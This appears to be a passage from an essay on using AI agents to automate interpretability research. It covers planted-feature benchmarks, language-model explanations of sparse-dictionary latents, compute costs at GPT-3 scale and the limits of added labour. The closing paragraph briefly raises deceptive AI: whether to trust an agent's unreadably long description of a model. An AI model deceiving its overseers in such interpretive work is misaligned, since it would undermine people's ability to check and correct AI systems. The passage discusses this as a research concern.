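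Automation should help most where a program can check the answer. In artificial networks with planted features, an agent can try a new method, measure how many features it recovers and try again without human help. ARC's tiny models offer another such test. If agents found a better method on these problems, researchers could try it on GPT-2. Automation could therefore remove a conceptual obstacle as well as save labour, but success on networks with planted features doesn't guarantee that real models have the same structure.

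Paulo and Belrose tried running Pythia on written explanations of its latents, with a language model predicting from the explanations which latents were active. The predictor correctly ruled out about 80 per cent of inactive latents, but would have needed to rule out 99.9 per cent to keep false positives from outnumbering active latents. A better language model with better explanations might get much closer. But with a million latents in each of GPT-3's 96 layers, the same procedure would take about 100 million predictions per token. To avoid this, agents would have to write explanations as short programs that take little compute to run, or find a description with far fewer parts.

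More labour alone would not reduce the part of the reconstruction error that stays nearly constant as dictionaries grow, or show which of several equally accurate explanations describes how the model actually works. Both problems need new methods or new theory. Agents may well contribute to these, but it is much harder to forecast when they will appear than how quickly agents will label a hundred million latents.

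Agents could also change what it means to understand a model. Suppose that in 2030 an agent can answer detailed questions about GPT-3 and correctly predict its behaviour on new text, using a description far too long for a person to read. Because the person would be relying on another system, Gao's critic would not count this as full human understanding, and it would not meet the strictest meaning of "disentangled". An engineer might not mind if the predictions were right, but someone worried about deceptive AI would have to decide whether to trust the agent.
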